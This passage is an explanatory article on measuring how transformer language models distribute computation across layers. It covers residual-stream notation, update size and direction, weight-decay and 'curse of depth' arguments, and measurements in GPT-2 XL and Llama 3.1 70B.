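# Measuring how transformer computation is spread across layers

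## Layers, updates and three meanings of "spread"

A transformer is a neural network that processes text through a stack of similar units called layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the design for translation. Most large language models now use a "decoder-only" version, which works through a text from left to right and predicts what comes next at every point. The smallest GPT-2, from 2019, has 12 layers, and the largest Llama 3, from 2024, has 126.

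Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, have tried to measure how the work of a prediction is distributed across a model's layers. This is partly for practical reasons, since engineers can remove layers that contribute little, but the larger question is what depth is for. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ask whether deeper models combine earlier results into computations that a shallow model cannot perform, or do the same kinds of computation in more, smaller steps.

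Researchers can measure the length of the vector that each layer adds, decode a prediction from an intermediate layer (the "logit lens"), or skip a layer and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. The results do not always agree, partly because "spread" covers several different properties, which take a little notation to tell apart.

### From text to a probability

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000. An embedding matrix W_E holds one vector for each of them, and the model looks up the vector for the token at each position. That vector is the starting state, h_0. (GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the position.)

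Every layer contains two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current token and each preceding one, then sums transformed versions of their vectors according to those weights. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector already at that position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it.

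GPT-2 and Llama are pre-norm transformers, meaning that they normalise the input of each sublayer but leave the stream itself alone. With h_l for the stream after layer l and u_l for the update that layer l adds, one layer does this:

```
a_l = Attention_l( Norm(h_(l-1)) )
m_l = MLP_l( Norm(h_(l-1) + a_l) )
u_l = a_l + m_l
h_l = h_(l-1) + u_l
```

Substituting the last line into itself, from the top layer L down to the embedding, gives

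```
h_L = h_0 + u_1 + u_2 + ... + u_L
```

The final state is therefore exactly the embedding plus the sum of all updates. Post-norm transformers normalise the stream after each addition, which rescales what earlier layers added, so this sum no longer gives their final state. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) covers both pre-norm and post-norm models, as well as models that run attention and MLP in parallel instead of in sequence. The parallel arrangement changes the MLP's input, but the updates still add up in the same way.

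To make a prediction, the model normalises h_L once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. The result is one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

```
logits = W_U Norm(h_L)
p_i = exp(logit_i) / sum over j of exp(logit_j)
```

With two tokens, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

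The model computes u_l from h_(l-1), which already contains every earlier update, so the sum alone doesn't show whether u_l would have been the same without them. The sum does separate out the part that doesn't depend on any layer. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, whose logits are W_U W_E applied to the current token. At best, such a model can learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack", so any use of the wider context has to come from the updates.

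### Cosine similarity and KL divergence

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The similarity of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 24/25, or 0.96, and it stays 0.96 if one of them becomes ten times longer.

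KL divergence compares two probability distributions, p and q, over the same tokens:

```
KL(p || q) = sum over i of p_i log(p_i / q_i)
```

In words: draw tokens at the rates that p gives, and average how much more log-probability p assigns to them than q does. The result is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. The order matters. For p = (0.5, 0.5) and q = (0.9, 0.1), KL(p || q) is 0.51, while KL(q || p) is 0.37. (These values use natural logarithms and their unit is the nat; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

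This asymmetry has already caused some confusion. In *interpreting GPT*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2020) plotted the KL divergence between GPT-2's final prediction and the predictions decoded at earlier layers, and described a jump after the first layer followed by a smooth approach to the output. After a reader objected, nostalgebraist added that this picture was misleading, because KL divergence does not measure distance along a path through any space. An equal drop in KL divergence at every layer is therefore not evidence that the layers make updates of equal size.

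### GPT-2 and the Llama family

Much of the evidence comes from GPT-2, Meta's Llama models and families with a similar design, such as Alibaba's Qwen. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes GPT-2. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes the design that Llama 3 kept with small changes (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

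| | GPT-2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12, 24, 36 or 48 | 32, 80 or 126 |
| Length of the state vector | 768 to 1,600 | 4,096 to 16,384 |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm |
| Token position | added to the embedding | encoded inside each layer |
| Embedding and unembedding | one shared matrix (tied) | two matrices (untied) |

The two normalisations differ by one step. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain:

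```
LayerNorm(x) = gain * (x - mean(x)) / std(x) + bias
RMSNorm(x)   = gain * x / sqrt(mean(x^2))
```

With either kind of normalization, doubling the whole stream leaves the input of the next sublayer unchanged. An update of a given length therefore has less effect when the stream is already long, so researchers usually report relative update size, the length of the update divided by the length of the stream it joins. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean. If a layer adds the same number to every coordinate, the stream can get longer, but the subtraction removes that addition before it reaches any later sublayer. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, so some of an update's measured length may have no effect.

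Weight tying affects where the stream starts. GPT-2 uses the same matrix W to embed tokens and, transposed, to unembed them, so decoding h_0 gives back roughly the input token. Models with untied matrices have no such starting point. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, compared each token's input and output vectors in an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open research model, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.012. The average reached only 0.574 even after they fitted the best linear map from one set of vectors to the other. *Representational Capacity* (2026) likewise found the two vectors largely orthogonal in several untied models. An untied model therefore has to move the state from the input embedding space to the output embedding space somewhere in its layers, and that movement will show up in the updates whether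 or not it involves anything a person would call reasoning.

Llama models generally have untied embeddings, but *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists the small Llama 3.2 models among those that still tie them. Qwen3 models have tied embeddings up to 4 billion parameters and untied embeddings from 8 billion. Comparing a small and a large model from the same family can therefore also mean comparing a tied model with an untied one.

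### Size, timing and dependence

Computation can be called evenly spread across layers when the layers' updates are similar in size. Plotting relative update size against layer number shows whether they are. If each of 32 layers changes the stream by the same proportion, computation is evenly spread in this sense, whatever the updates accomplish.

"Spread" can also refer to timing, meaning whether the prediction forms gradually or suddenly. To measure this, one decodes each intermediate state into a probability distribution and computes its KL divergence from the final one. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) points out that decoding h_l directly amounts to assuming that all the remaining updates are zero. GPT-2 shows both patterns. Nostalgebraist found that its decoded predictions usually converge gradually, often getting close to the final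 answer long before the last layer. But in a passage that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the very last layers. Updates of equal size are compatible with either pattern, since nine layers could add vectors in directions that the unembedding ignores and a tenth could turn their sum into an answer.

"Spread" can also refer to dependence, meaning how many layers need the output of earlier ones. A transformer has no loop from its upper layers back to its lower ones, so its depth limits how many sequential steps it can take while processing a token. A trained model need not use all of those steps. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, made this point about residual networks, an earlier design with the same additive structure. Expanding n layers gives 2^n paths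 from input to output, because a path can go through or around each layer. Deleting a layer removes half of the paths, yet Veit et al. could delete whole layers without hurting performance, which they took as a sign that the layers did not strongly depend on each other.

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, give dependence an exact definition. Write g_j(h) for the update that layer j produces when its input is h. For two layers i and j, with i coming first, the interaction term is

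```
d_ij(h) = g_j( h + g_i(h) ) - g_j(h)
```

This is the update of layer j with layer i in place, minus its update with layer i missing. If it is zero, layer j adds the same vector whether or not layer i is present. Kim and Lim divide the length of this term by the length of layer j's update with layer i in place. For neighbouring layers in seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families, the average ratio was between 0.30 and 0.43 at initialisation or the earliest available checkpoint, and between 0.52 and 0.80 at the end of training. They extended the definition to the part of an update that appears only when a whole group of layers is present and that no smaller group explains. For six layers in a row, the ratio rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.37–1.40 over training. The ratios can exceed 1 because the pieces of an update can partly cancel, so they are not fractions of the update. The results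 suggest that layers come to depend on their near neighbours through training. The paper did not measure groups of layers that are further apart.

Two models can match in the size and timing of their updates but differ in how their layers depend on each other. Suppose models P and Q each have ten layers and no normalisation, and v is the vector that takes the starting state to the finished answer. In P, every layer adds v/10 whatever its input. In Q, a layer adds v/10 only if all the earlier portions are already in the stream, and otherwise adds nothing. On an ordinary run, P and Q pass through identical states, so their updates are equally long and any prediction decoded along the way is the same. But P could run all ten layers at once and add up the results, while Q has to run them in order. If layer 1 is removed, P loses a tenth of v and Q loses all of it. No measure that uses only the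 states from an ordinary run can distinguish these models, so evidence about dependence has to come from changing something and recomputing.

Real models fall somewhere between P and Q. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) ran neighbouring layers of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B as parallel pairs, giving both layers in a pair the same input. In the notation above, each pair produces h + g_i(h) + g_j(h), which is the normal result without the interaction term. Doing this from layer 4 to layer 29 cut the number of sequential steps from 32 to 19 and raised perplexity from 6.2 to 9.1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct token, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 16% to 11%. Calvo González and colleagues call the degradation minor, which seems generous. Still, the model kept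 working with thirteen interaction terms missing, whereas a model built like Q would have failed. Groups of three performed worse than pairs.

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) also ran the middle layers of Llama 2 7B in parallel, then fed the result back through the same parallel block. Three passes did significantly better than one, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the block. One would expect this if the layers use each other's output and the repeated passes let them do some of that again.

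Published figures for "effective depth" vary with the definition used. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, define it in three ways: the point where the average cosine similarity between updates and stream turns from negative to positive, where the KL divergence between decoded and final predictions drops below half its maximum, and where the overlap between the top five tokens of those predictions first exceeds 0.3. For the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B on HellaSwag, a test of language understanding, these definitions put the effective depth at 69%, 95% and 97% of the stack. None of these figures measures dependence, since all of them come from the states of an ordinary run.

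### A toy model

A model small enough to check by hand makes the measures in later sections easier to compare. It has three layers, a stream of two coordinates and a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B. The logit of A is the first coordinate and the logit of B is the second.

The toy model leaves out normalisation, as Elhage and colleagues do in their small models. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* gives some reason to think this is acceptable. It shows that, with further training, LayerNorm layers can be removed from every GPT-2 model, raising the loss of the largest by only 0.03. But normalisation is part of the reason relative update size matters, so the toy model is a poor guide to real models on that point.

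| Layer | Update | State after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | none | h_0 = (1, 0) |
| 1 | u_1 = (0, 1) | h_1 = (1, 1) |
| 2 | u_2 = (0.5, 0.5) | h_2 = (1.5, 1.5) |
| 3 | u_3 = (−0.5, 0) | h_3 = (1, 1.5) |

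## Theoretical reasons to expect computation to spread out

Unlike the arbitrary updates in the toy model, a real model's updates result from training. Researchers have offered several reasons to think that training favours many small updates over a few large ones. Most of these reasons concern the size of updates. They bear less on when a prediction forms, and very little on whether later layers depend on earlier ones.

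### The weight-decay argument

Nostalgebraist made one such argument in *interpreting GPT* to explain why decoding GPT-2's intermediate states works at all. A model could rotate its whole state at every layer and undo the rotations at the end. The unembedding would then produce nonsense at every layer before the last. Nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this.

The residual connection is one reason to expect computation to spread out across layers. A layer computes h + f(h), so it can easily learn the identity by making f(h) zero, whereas a layer without the connection would have to learn to copy its input. Successive layers therefore tend to keep using the same coordinates.

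The other is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. This is almost the same as adding a penalty on the sum of squared weights to the loss. Suppose that a prediction requires the stream to move a distance of 1 in some direction, and that a layer needs a weight of size c to move it by c. If one layer makes the whole change, the penalty is 1. If the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 each make 1/48 of it, the penalty is 48 × (1/48)², or 1/48. In general, for any way of dividing the change among L layers,

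```
c_1 + ... + c_L = 1   implies   c_1^2 + ... + c_L^2 >= 1/L
```

with equality only when all the shares are the same. On this argument, weight decay should produce updates of equal size.

The argument assumes that layers can split up the change, which seems doubtful for something like copying a name from earlier in the text. Forty-eight layers could each copy a forty-eighth of the name, but each would need its own weights for finding it, and the model would have to repeat the search 48 times.

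The arithmetic also assumes one weight matrix per layer. An MLP has at least two in a row, and *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space* (Gai and Zhang, 2021) shows that the product of their sizes limits the length of the update. If the matrices have sizes a and b, an update of length c needs ab = c. The penalty is smallest when a = b = √c, where it equals 2c. For a total change of length 1, the penalty is then 2 in one layer and 48 × 2/48 = 2 when split over 48 layers. Llama's MLPs have three matrices, two of which produce vectors that the layer multiplies together. If we treat the activation function as roughly linear, the smallest penalty becomes 3c^(2/3). Splitting the change over 48 layers then raises the total penalty from 3 to about 10.9, so for this kind of MLP the penalty alone would favour concentrating the change.

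Gai and Zhang still conclude that weight decay pushes residual networks towards an even spread. For a given start and end, the sum of the squared lengths of all updates is smallest when the state moves in a straight line in equal steps. They prove that this sum is at most a constant times the weight penalty if the weights stay within a fixed bound. But this limit doesn't show that the network with the smallest penalty takes equal steps. The experimental support is better. Gai and Zhang found that the paths through their trained networks tended towards straight lines, and *Residual Alignment* (2024) reports that in residual networks that generalise well, the successive states of an input are equally spaced on a line. Both results come from ResNets, the earlier residual architecture, not from language models.

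Normalisation causes a further problem, because it means that a change of 1 has no fixed weight penalty. If we halve the embedding matrix of a pre-norm model with untied embeddings, along with the output matrix (and any output bias) of every sublayer, every state becomes half as long. Each normalisation step cancels the difference, so the model makes the same predictions with a smaller weight penalty. An update's size therefore matters relative to the length of the stream, and a layer that adds to a long stream can produce a long enough update by increasing the gain in its normalisation step while keeping its weight matrices small. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests that long updates usually come from this increased gain, since regularisation keeps the weights small.

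Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a fairly direct test in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters with five strengths of weight decay, and counted a layer as useful if replacing it with its best linear approximation raised the loss by more than 10%. The useful share was 0.75 without weight decay, 0.81 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.69 at 1.0, or 12, 13 and 11 of the 16 layers. This score measures nonlinear work rather than whether update sizes are equal, so it doesn't test nostalgebraist's claim exactly. Still, if weight decay were the main reason that models use many layers, one would expect a model trained without it to have far fewer useful layers.

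Nostalgebraist also noticed a conflict with the argument. If the state changes bit by bit, early layers should decode to something like the input token and late layers to the output, with a gradual changeover in between. But GPT-2's state jumps after the first layer. The jump was much smaller when nostalgebraist measured divergence from the input instead of from the output, and the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, so the model had not discarded it entirely. Even so, the state still changed quickly at the first layer, which the equal-split arithmetic doesn't explain.

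A penalty on squared weights can even produce such a jump. In *Hamiltonian Mechanics of Feature Learning*, Jacot and Kaiser (2024) analyse "leaky" residual networks, in which each layer also shrinks the existing state, so that preserving the state requires weights. A state that occupies fewer dimensions can be preserved with less total weight. The penalty therefore favours both small steps and low-dimensional states, and in very deep networks the second effect is stronger. The state jumps to a low-dimensional form, changes slowly through most of the layers, and jumps again to reach the output. These networks have no attention or normalisation, so the theory is only a candidate explanation for GPT-2's first layer, but it shows that weight decay need not spread computation evenly.

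### Iterative refinement and ensembles of short paths

Two older accounts of residual networks predict gradual change without relying on weight decay. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, start from the loss. Let loss(h) be the loss the network would have if it decoded the state h immediately. If every update is small, a first-order expansion gives

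```
loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_0) + sum over l of u_l · gradient of loss at h_(l-1)
```

Each term is negative when the layer's update points in a direction that lowers the loss, so training encourages every layer to lower the loss a little further. In effect, each layer takes a step of gradient descent on the state. This view predicts that updates will be small and aligned with the negative gradient, and that the decoded prediction will improve steadily from layer to layer.

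Jastrzębski and colleagues checked this on networks that classify small images. On average, the updates at every block (a ResNet's equivalent of a layer) did point in a direction that lowers the loss, most clearly in the upper blocks. But in two of the four architectures, the first few blocks made changes up to twice the length of the state, too large for the first-order expansion to be valid, and removing those blocks severely hurt performance. They concluded that early blocks mostly build new representations and later ones refine them. Pure refinement would also suggest that the later blocks could share one set of weights, but networks with naively shared blocks performed badly.

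*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* treats a network of n blocks as an ensemble of 2^n paths. In a 110-layer network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. But the gradient that reaches the input along a path shrinks roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it, so most of the gradient comes from paths only 10 to 34 layers deep. Training therefore acts mainly on short paths, and the network should behave like a large ensemble of shallow networks, losing accuracy smoothly as members are removed. Deleting 10 of the 54 blocks leaves about a thousandth of the paths, yet the error rate was still only around 0.2. Swapping blocks also raised the error smoothly.

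The refinement and ensemble views both predict that removing a single late layer does little harm, so that experiment can't distinguish them. They differ on how the remaining layers respond. If layers refine the state, a later layer receives the error that the missing one would have reduced and can correct part of it. In a true ensemble, the members don't respond to one another, so the interaction term d_ij would be zero. Kim and Lim measured large interaction terms between neighbouring layers of trained language models, which is evidence against a pure ensemble. These terms are consistent with refinement, but equally consistent with a chain of distinct steps.

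### The square-root baseline

On either view, one might expect a layer that is doing its share to have the same relative update size as every other. In a pre-norm model this is the wrong expectation. Suppose that the embedding and every update have length 1, and that each update is at right angles to the stream it joins. By Pythagoras, every layer adds 1 to the squared length of the stream:

```
|h_l|^2 = |h_(l-1)|^2 + 1 = l + 1
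relative update size of layer l = 1 / |h_(l-1)| = 1 / sqrt(l)
```

Relative update size falls from 1 at the first layer to 0.5 at layer 4, 0.25 at layer 16 and 0.14 at layer 48, even though all the updates are equally long and each accounts for the same share of the final state's squared length.

Right angles are a natural starting assumption because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. In the 4,096 dimensions of the smallest Llama 3, the cosine similarity of two random vectors is typically about 1/64. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* gives the same derivation for independent random updates, and *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) likewise finds that the variance of a pre-norm transformer's stream grows linearly with depth. (Variance here means the variance of the vector's coordinates. If their mean is zero, it is the squared length divided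 by the number of coordinates, so linear growth in variance is square-root growth in length.)

Other assumptions give very different profiles:

| Updates | Stream length after layer l | Relative update size at layer l | At layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal length, orthogonal to the stream | √(l + 1) | 1/√l | 0.14 |
| Equal length, all in the same direction as the embedding | l + 1 | 1/l | 0.02 |
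| Orthogonal, always a quarter of the stream's length | 1.0625^(l/2) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The equally spaced line that *Residual Alignment* describes would be close to the second row if the embedding points in the same direction as the line. A network could thus have updates of equal length at every layer and a relative update size of 2% at layer 48. For the relative size to stay constant across layers, updates have to grow in proportion to the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* argues that something like this happens, because to overwrite what is already in the stream, a layer needs an update about as long as the stream itself.

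### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* that the growth of the residual stream makes the deeper layers of pre-norm models approach the identity function, so that these layers contribute little.

Their derivation assumes that the stream's coordinates and the weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, that the weights have the same variance in every layer, and that attention spreads about evenly over positions. Write s_l for the standard deviation of the coordinates of h_l. Because normalisation fixes the scale of each sublayer's input, the variance of its output depends only on the weights. One layer therefore changes the variance as follows, where c is the variance of the update and r reflects any correlation between the update and the stream:

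```
s_l^2 = s_(l-1)^2 + c + r * s_(l-1)
```

From this Sun and colleagues obtain growth that is at least linear and at most exponential in the number of layers.

The next step concerns derivatives. The derivative of h_l with respect to h_(l-1) is the identity matrix plus a term that passes through the normalisation step. Normalisation divides by s_(l-1), so this extra term shrinks as the stream grows. Multiplying over all layers gives a limit on how strongly the final state can respond to the embedding, with A and B constant across layers:

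```
|| dh_L / dh_0 || <= product over l of ( 1 + A/s_(l-1) + B/s_(l-1)^2 )
```

If the variance grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so quickly that the product stays below a fixed number no matter how many layers the model has. Sun and colleagues infer that the later layers of a very deep model must be close to the identity.

The weak point of the argument is the exponential growth. If updates and stream are independent, as the derivation assumes, r is zero and the variance grows linearly, as in the square-root baseline. If r is positive, s_l increases by about r/2 per layer and the variance grows quadratically. The exponential figure appears only because the proof replaces every s_l with its starting value, which gives a valid but very loose upper limit. With c = 0, r = 1 and a starting value of 1, the recursion produces a variance of a little under 600 after 48 layers, while the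 upper limit is 2^48, or about 280 trillion.

With linear or quadratic growth, layers still approach the identity with depth, but slowly enough that the product limiting their combined effect grows without bound. The layers of the square-root baseline also approach the identity, yet all of them contribute. The derivation therefore gives a reason to expect late layers to have small relative effects, but it doesn't establish that they have almost none.

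Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. It lowered the perplexity of a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters from 17.02 to 15.71, and in a model with 130 million parameters it made removing the deeper layers more harmful. The explanation for these gains is less certain than the gains themselves. If updates shrink in proportion to the input and the weights stay the same, the update of layer 48 in the square-root baseline has length 1/√48 and joins a stream of length 2.3, so its relative size falls from 0.14 to 0.06. This happens because the remedy shortens the late updates by more than it shortens the stream. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) independently found no discernible improvement in the use of later layers and concluded that LayerNorm Scaling concentrates computation earlier.

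### LayerRoPE and the case for a growing stream

Many researchers still regard the growth as a defect. In *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, for example, Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026) replace normalisation with a bounded function designed to limit the growth. In *LayerRoPE*, Srivastava and Kanan (2026) instead view the growth as reflecting a code for a layer's position in the stack.

Srivastava and Kanan's evidence is the gain vectors of the normalisation steps in 16 trained language models from nine families. These vectors get longer and change direction with depth. In Llama 2 7B, the gains before the MLPs trace an arc of about 143 degrees when projected onto a plane. About 99% of the coordinates follow the same almost steady rise, and the remaining 1% account for the rotation. They compare this to rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Llama uses to encode a token's position as a rotation.

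LayerRoPE makes the pattern explicit. It replaces the separate gain vectors with one vector shared by all layers, which it multiplies by a power of the layer number and rotates by an angle that also depends on the layer number. It uses one such shared vector for what sublayers read from the stream and another for what they write back. In models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, LayerRoPE had a lower loss at every size than standard pre-norm and LayerNorm Scaling, and it matched the largest pre-norm model's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less training compute. Yet its stream's final variance was four times that of the pre-norm model and 14 times that of LayerNorm Scaling, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that growth in variance itself makes deep models inefficient. Srivastava and Kanan also report that models trained with LayerNorm Scaling learn gains that largely undo its scaling.

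One can read the layer number off the growing gains, but that doesn't show that the model uses them to encode position, and a layer with its own weights has no obvious need for that information. The increase in length may have a simpler explanation, which is that late layers add to a longer residual stream and need longer updates to affect it. A standard pre-norm layer has no gain on its output, so raising the input gain is one of the few ways to lengthen its updates. LayerRoPE adds an output gain, and the trained models then amplify the layers' outputs and damp their inputs, as one would expect if the layers needed longer updates. The rotation is harder to explain this way. In models of 134 million parameters that also normalise each sublayer's output, rotation alone lowered the loss from 3.072 to 3.053, compared with 3.035 for the change in length alone and 3.025 for both together.

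## Measuring the size and direction of each layer's update

Theory does not settle how small the late updates of a trained model are. Updates of equal length would shrink relative to the growing stream, but later layers have larger gains, which tend to make their updates larger. The updates are easy to measure by running text through the model, saving the stream after every layer, and subtracting each saved state from the next.

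### Relative update size and update cosine

Relative update size measures only length. The update cosine, which is the cosine similarity between a layer's update and the stream it joins, measures direction. With r for relative update size and c for the update cosine, layer l has

```
r = |u_l| / |h_(l-1)|
c = (u_l · h_(l-1)) / ( |u_l| |h_(l-1)| )
```

Csordás and colleagues also compute both numbers for each sublayer. They compare the attention output a_l with h_(l-1). The MLP output m_l is added to the residual stream after a_l, so they compare it with h_(l-1) + a_l. The sublayer figures don't necessarily add up to the layer figure. For example, if an MLP removes exactly what attention has just written, the layer's update is zero even though both sublayers have sizeable outputs.

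Together, r and c determine what an update does to the length and direction of the stream:

```
|h_l| / |h_(l-1)| = sqrt(1 + 2rc + r^2)
tan(angle between h_(l-1) and h_l) = r sqrt(1 - c^2) / (1 + rc)
```

The angle matters more to the next sublayer, because normalisation removes most information about length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the length of the stream as having almost no effect on the forward pass, though it still affects the gradients during training. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) point out in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that an update parallel to the stream changes its length but not its direction.

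Csordás and colleagues interpret the cosine in the usual way, treating directions in the stream as features, or properties of the text that the model represents. A cosine near zero then suggests that the layer is writing a new feature, a negative cosine that it is erasing an existing one, and a positive cosine that it is strengthening an existing one.

Csordás and colleagues note that one limit to this reading is superposition, the hypothesis that models store more features than the residual stream has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles. A layer could then write a new feature at 60 degrees to an existing one, giving a cosine of 0.5, without strengthening the existing feature.

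The other limit is that the cosine doesn't reveal a new feature when the same update also erases or strengthens existing ones. Suppose the stream is (1, 1, 0), with one feature per coordinate, and a layer adds (−1, 0, 1). The layer has replaced the first feature with the third, but the cosine is −0.5, which looks like erasure alone. If the layer instead adds (−0.5, 0.5, 0), the cosine is zero, which looks like new content, although the layer has only weakened the first feature and strengthened the second.

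An update with a negative cosine can still make the stream longer. By the formula above, the stream gets shorter only if c is below −r/2. For example, an update with a relative size of 0.4 and a cosine of −0.1 makes it about 4% longer.

### The toy model and a breadth score

These are the values for the three-layer toy model:

| Layer | Length of update | Relative size | Cosine | Stream length changes by | Stream turns by |
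|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +41% | 45° |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 | +50% | 0° |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.24 | −0.71 | −15% | 11° |

On the usual reading, layer 1 writes something new, layer 2 strengthens what is there and layer 3 erases part of it.

One can compress such a profile into a single number for how many layers share the work. Divide each update's length by the sum of all the lengths to get a share p_l for each layer, then compute

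```
breadth = 1 / (p_1^2 + p_2^2 + ... + p_L^2)
```

The breadth score equals L if all shares are the same and 1 if only one layer makes an update. The shares in the toy model are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, so its breadth is about 2.8 out of 3 layers. With relative sizes in place of lengths, the shares become 0.58, 0.29 and 0.14 and the breadth falls to 2.3, so the same model's updates look less evenly spread. The score also ignores direction. Two layers that add v and then −v count as two full contributors, even though their updates cancel.

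*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum of squared shares over the coordinates of one state to measure how much a few coordinates dominate that state.

### Exponential growth in GPT-2 XL

In 2023, interpretability researchers found that the stream of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, gets about 4.5% longer at each layer, a rate that was roughly constant from layer 5 to layer 41. Growth at that rate over all 48 layers would make the stream about eight times longer. The researchers measured the stream's length at each position on dozens of prompts and averaged over all positions except the first. GPT-4 had written most of the prompts to resemble GPT-2's training text, and the researchers wrote a few by hand.

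The square-root baseline gives nearly the same total growth, since √49 is 7, but most of its growth comes early. Between layers 5 and 41, the baseline multiplies the length by only 2.6, while growth of 4.5% per layer multiplies it by 4.9.

The stream's growth rate depends on both the size and the direction of the updates. To lengthen the stream by 4.5%, a layer needs a relative update size of 0.30 if the update is at right angles to the stream, but only 0.045 if it is parallel. The measured attention and MLP outputs were much too short to explain the growth if they were uncorrelated with the stream and each other, so some of the growth must have come from updates that pointed partly in the stream's existing direction.

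In many other open models, the norm of the residual stream also grew exponentially over long stretches of layers. It grew faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 and in DistilGPT-2, a compressed version of that model. In some models from EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, it shrank over part of the stack.

Every sublayer receives a normalised input, so the length of that input can't explain why outputs grow in later layers. The researchers considered whether later layers have larger weights, or whether the state has some property, such as the number of features it contains, that survives normalisation and makes the outputs longer.

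Their evidence favoured larger weights as the explanation. The matrices that attention heads use to transform and write information grew at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the researchers fed random normalised vectors to the MLPs, the outputs got longer with depth, and between layers 30 and 43 they grew at the same rate as on real text. The explanation had gaps, though. Random vectors produced much longer outputs than real states did, partly because they activated about four times as many neurons, and none of the MLPs' individual weight matrices grew at the expected rate.

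The researchers counted the normalisation gains as part of the weights. Srivastava and Kanan later found that gains lengthen with depth, most strongly in those before the MLPs. This trend may therefore be part of the same cause.

The researchers' favoured guess was that training produces such weights because normalisation makes it hard to cancel a feature but easy to overshadow it. To delete a vector v, a later layer has to write −v at the right length, but its normalised input doesn't reveal that length. Writing new features 4.5% larger at each layer avoids the problem, and a feature that no later layer maintains then loses half its relative size in about 16 layers.

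The first position offers some support for this, because the stream there grew steeply and later shrank. The first token can't attend to any other, and in these tests it was always the same end-of-text marker, so its state was the same for every prompt. A layer could therefore learn exactly how much to subtract. The stream also shrank in some EleutherAI models, which is harder to explain unless those models can predict the stream's length well enough to cancel features at ordinary positions too.

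Figliolia and Millidge treat the same missing information as a design flaw. A pre-norm layer can adjust its output to the average length of the stream, but not to the length at a particular token, so its output will be too small for some tokens and too large for others. Their alternative architecture tracks length and direction separately. It removes the part of each update that is parallel to the stream and rescales the rest. The new architecture evened out the layers' contributions and lowered the training loss, especially in the deepest models.

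LayerRoPE's output gains also let late layers make longer updates, so both designs may help for the same reason, even though LayerRoPE lowered the loss with a longer residual stream.

### Llama 3.1 70B and the change at the middle

Csordás and colleagues measured relative update size and the cosine in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B, using ten random problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The stream grew rapidly with depth, while the sublayer outputs grew more slowly. Relative update size was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

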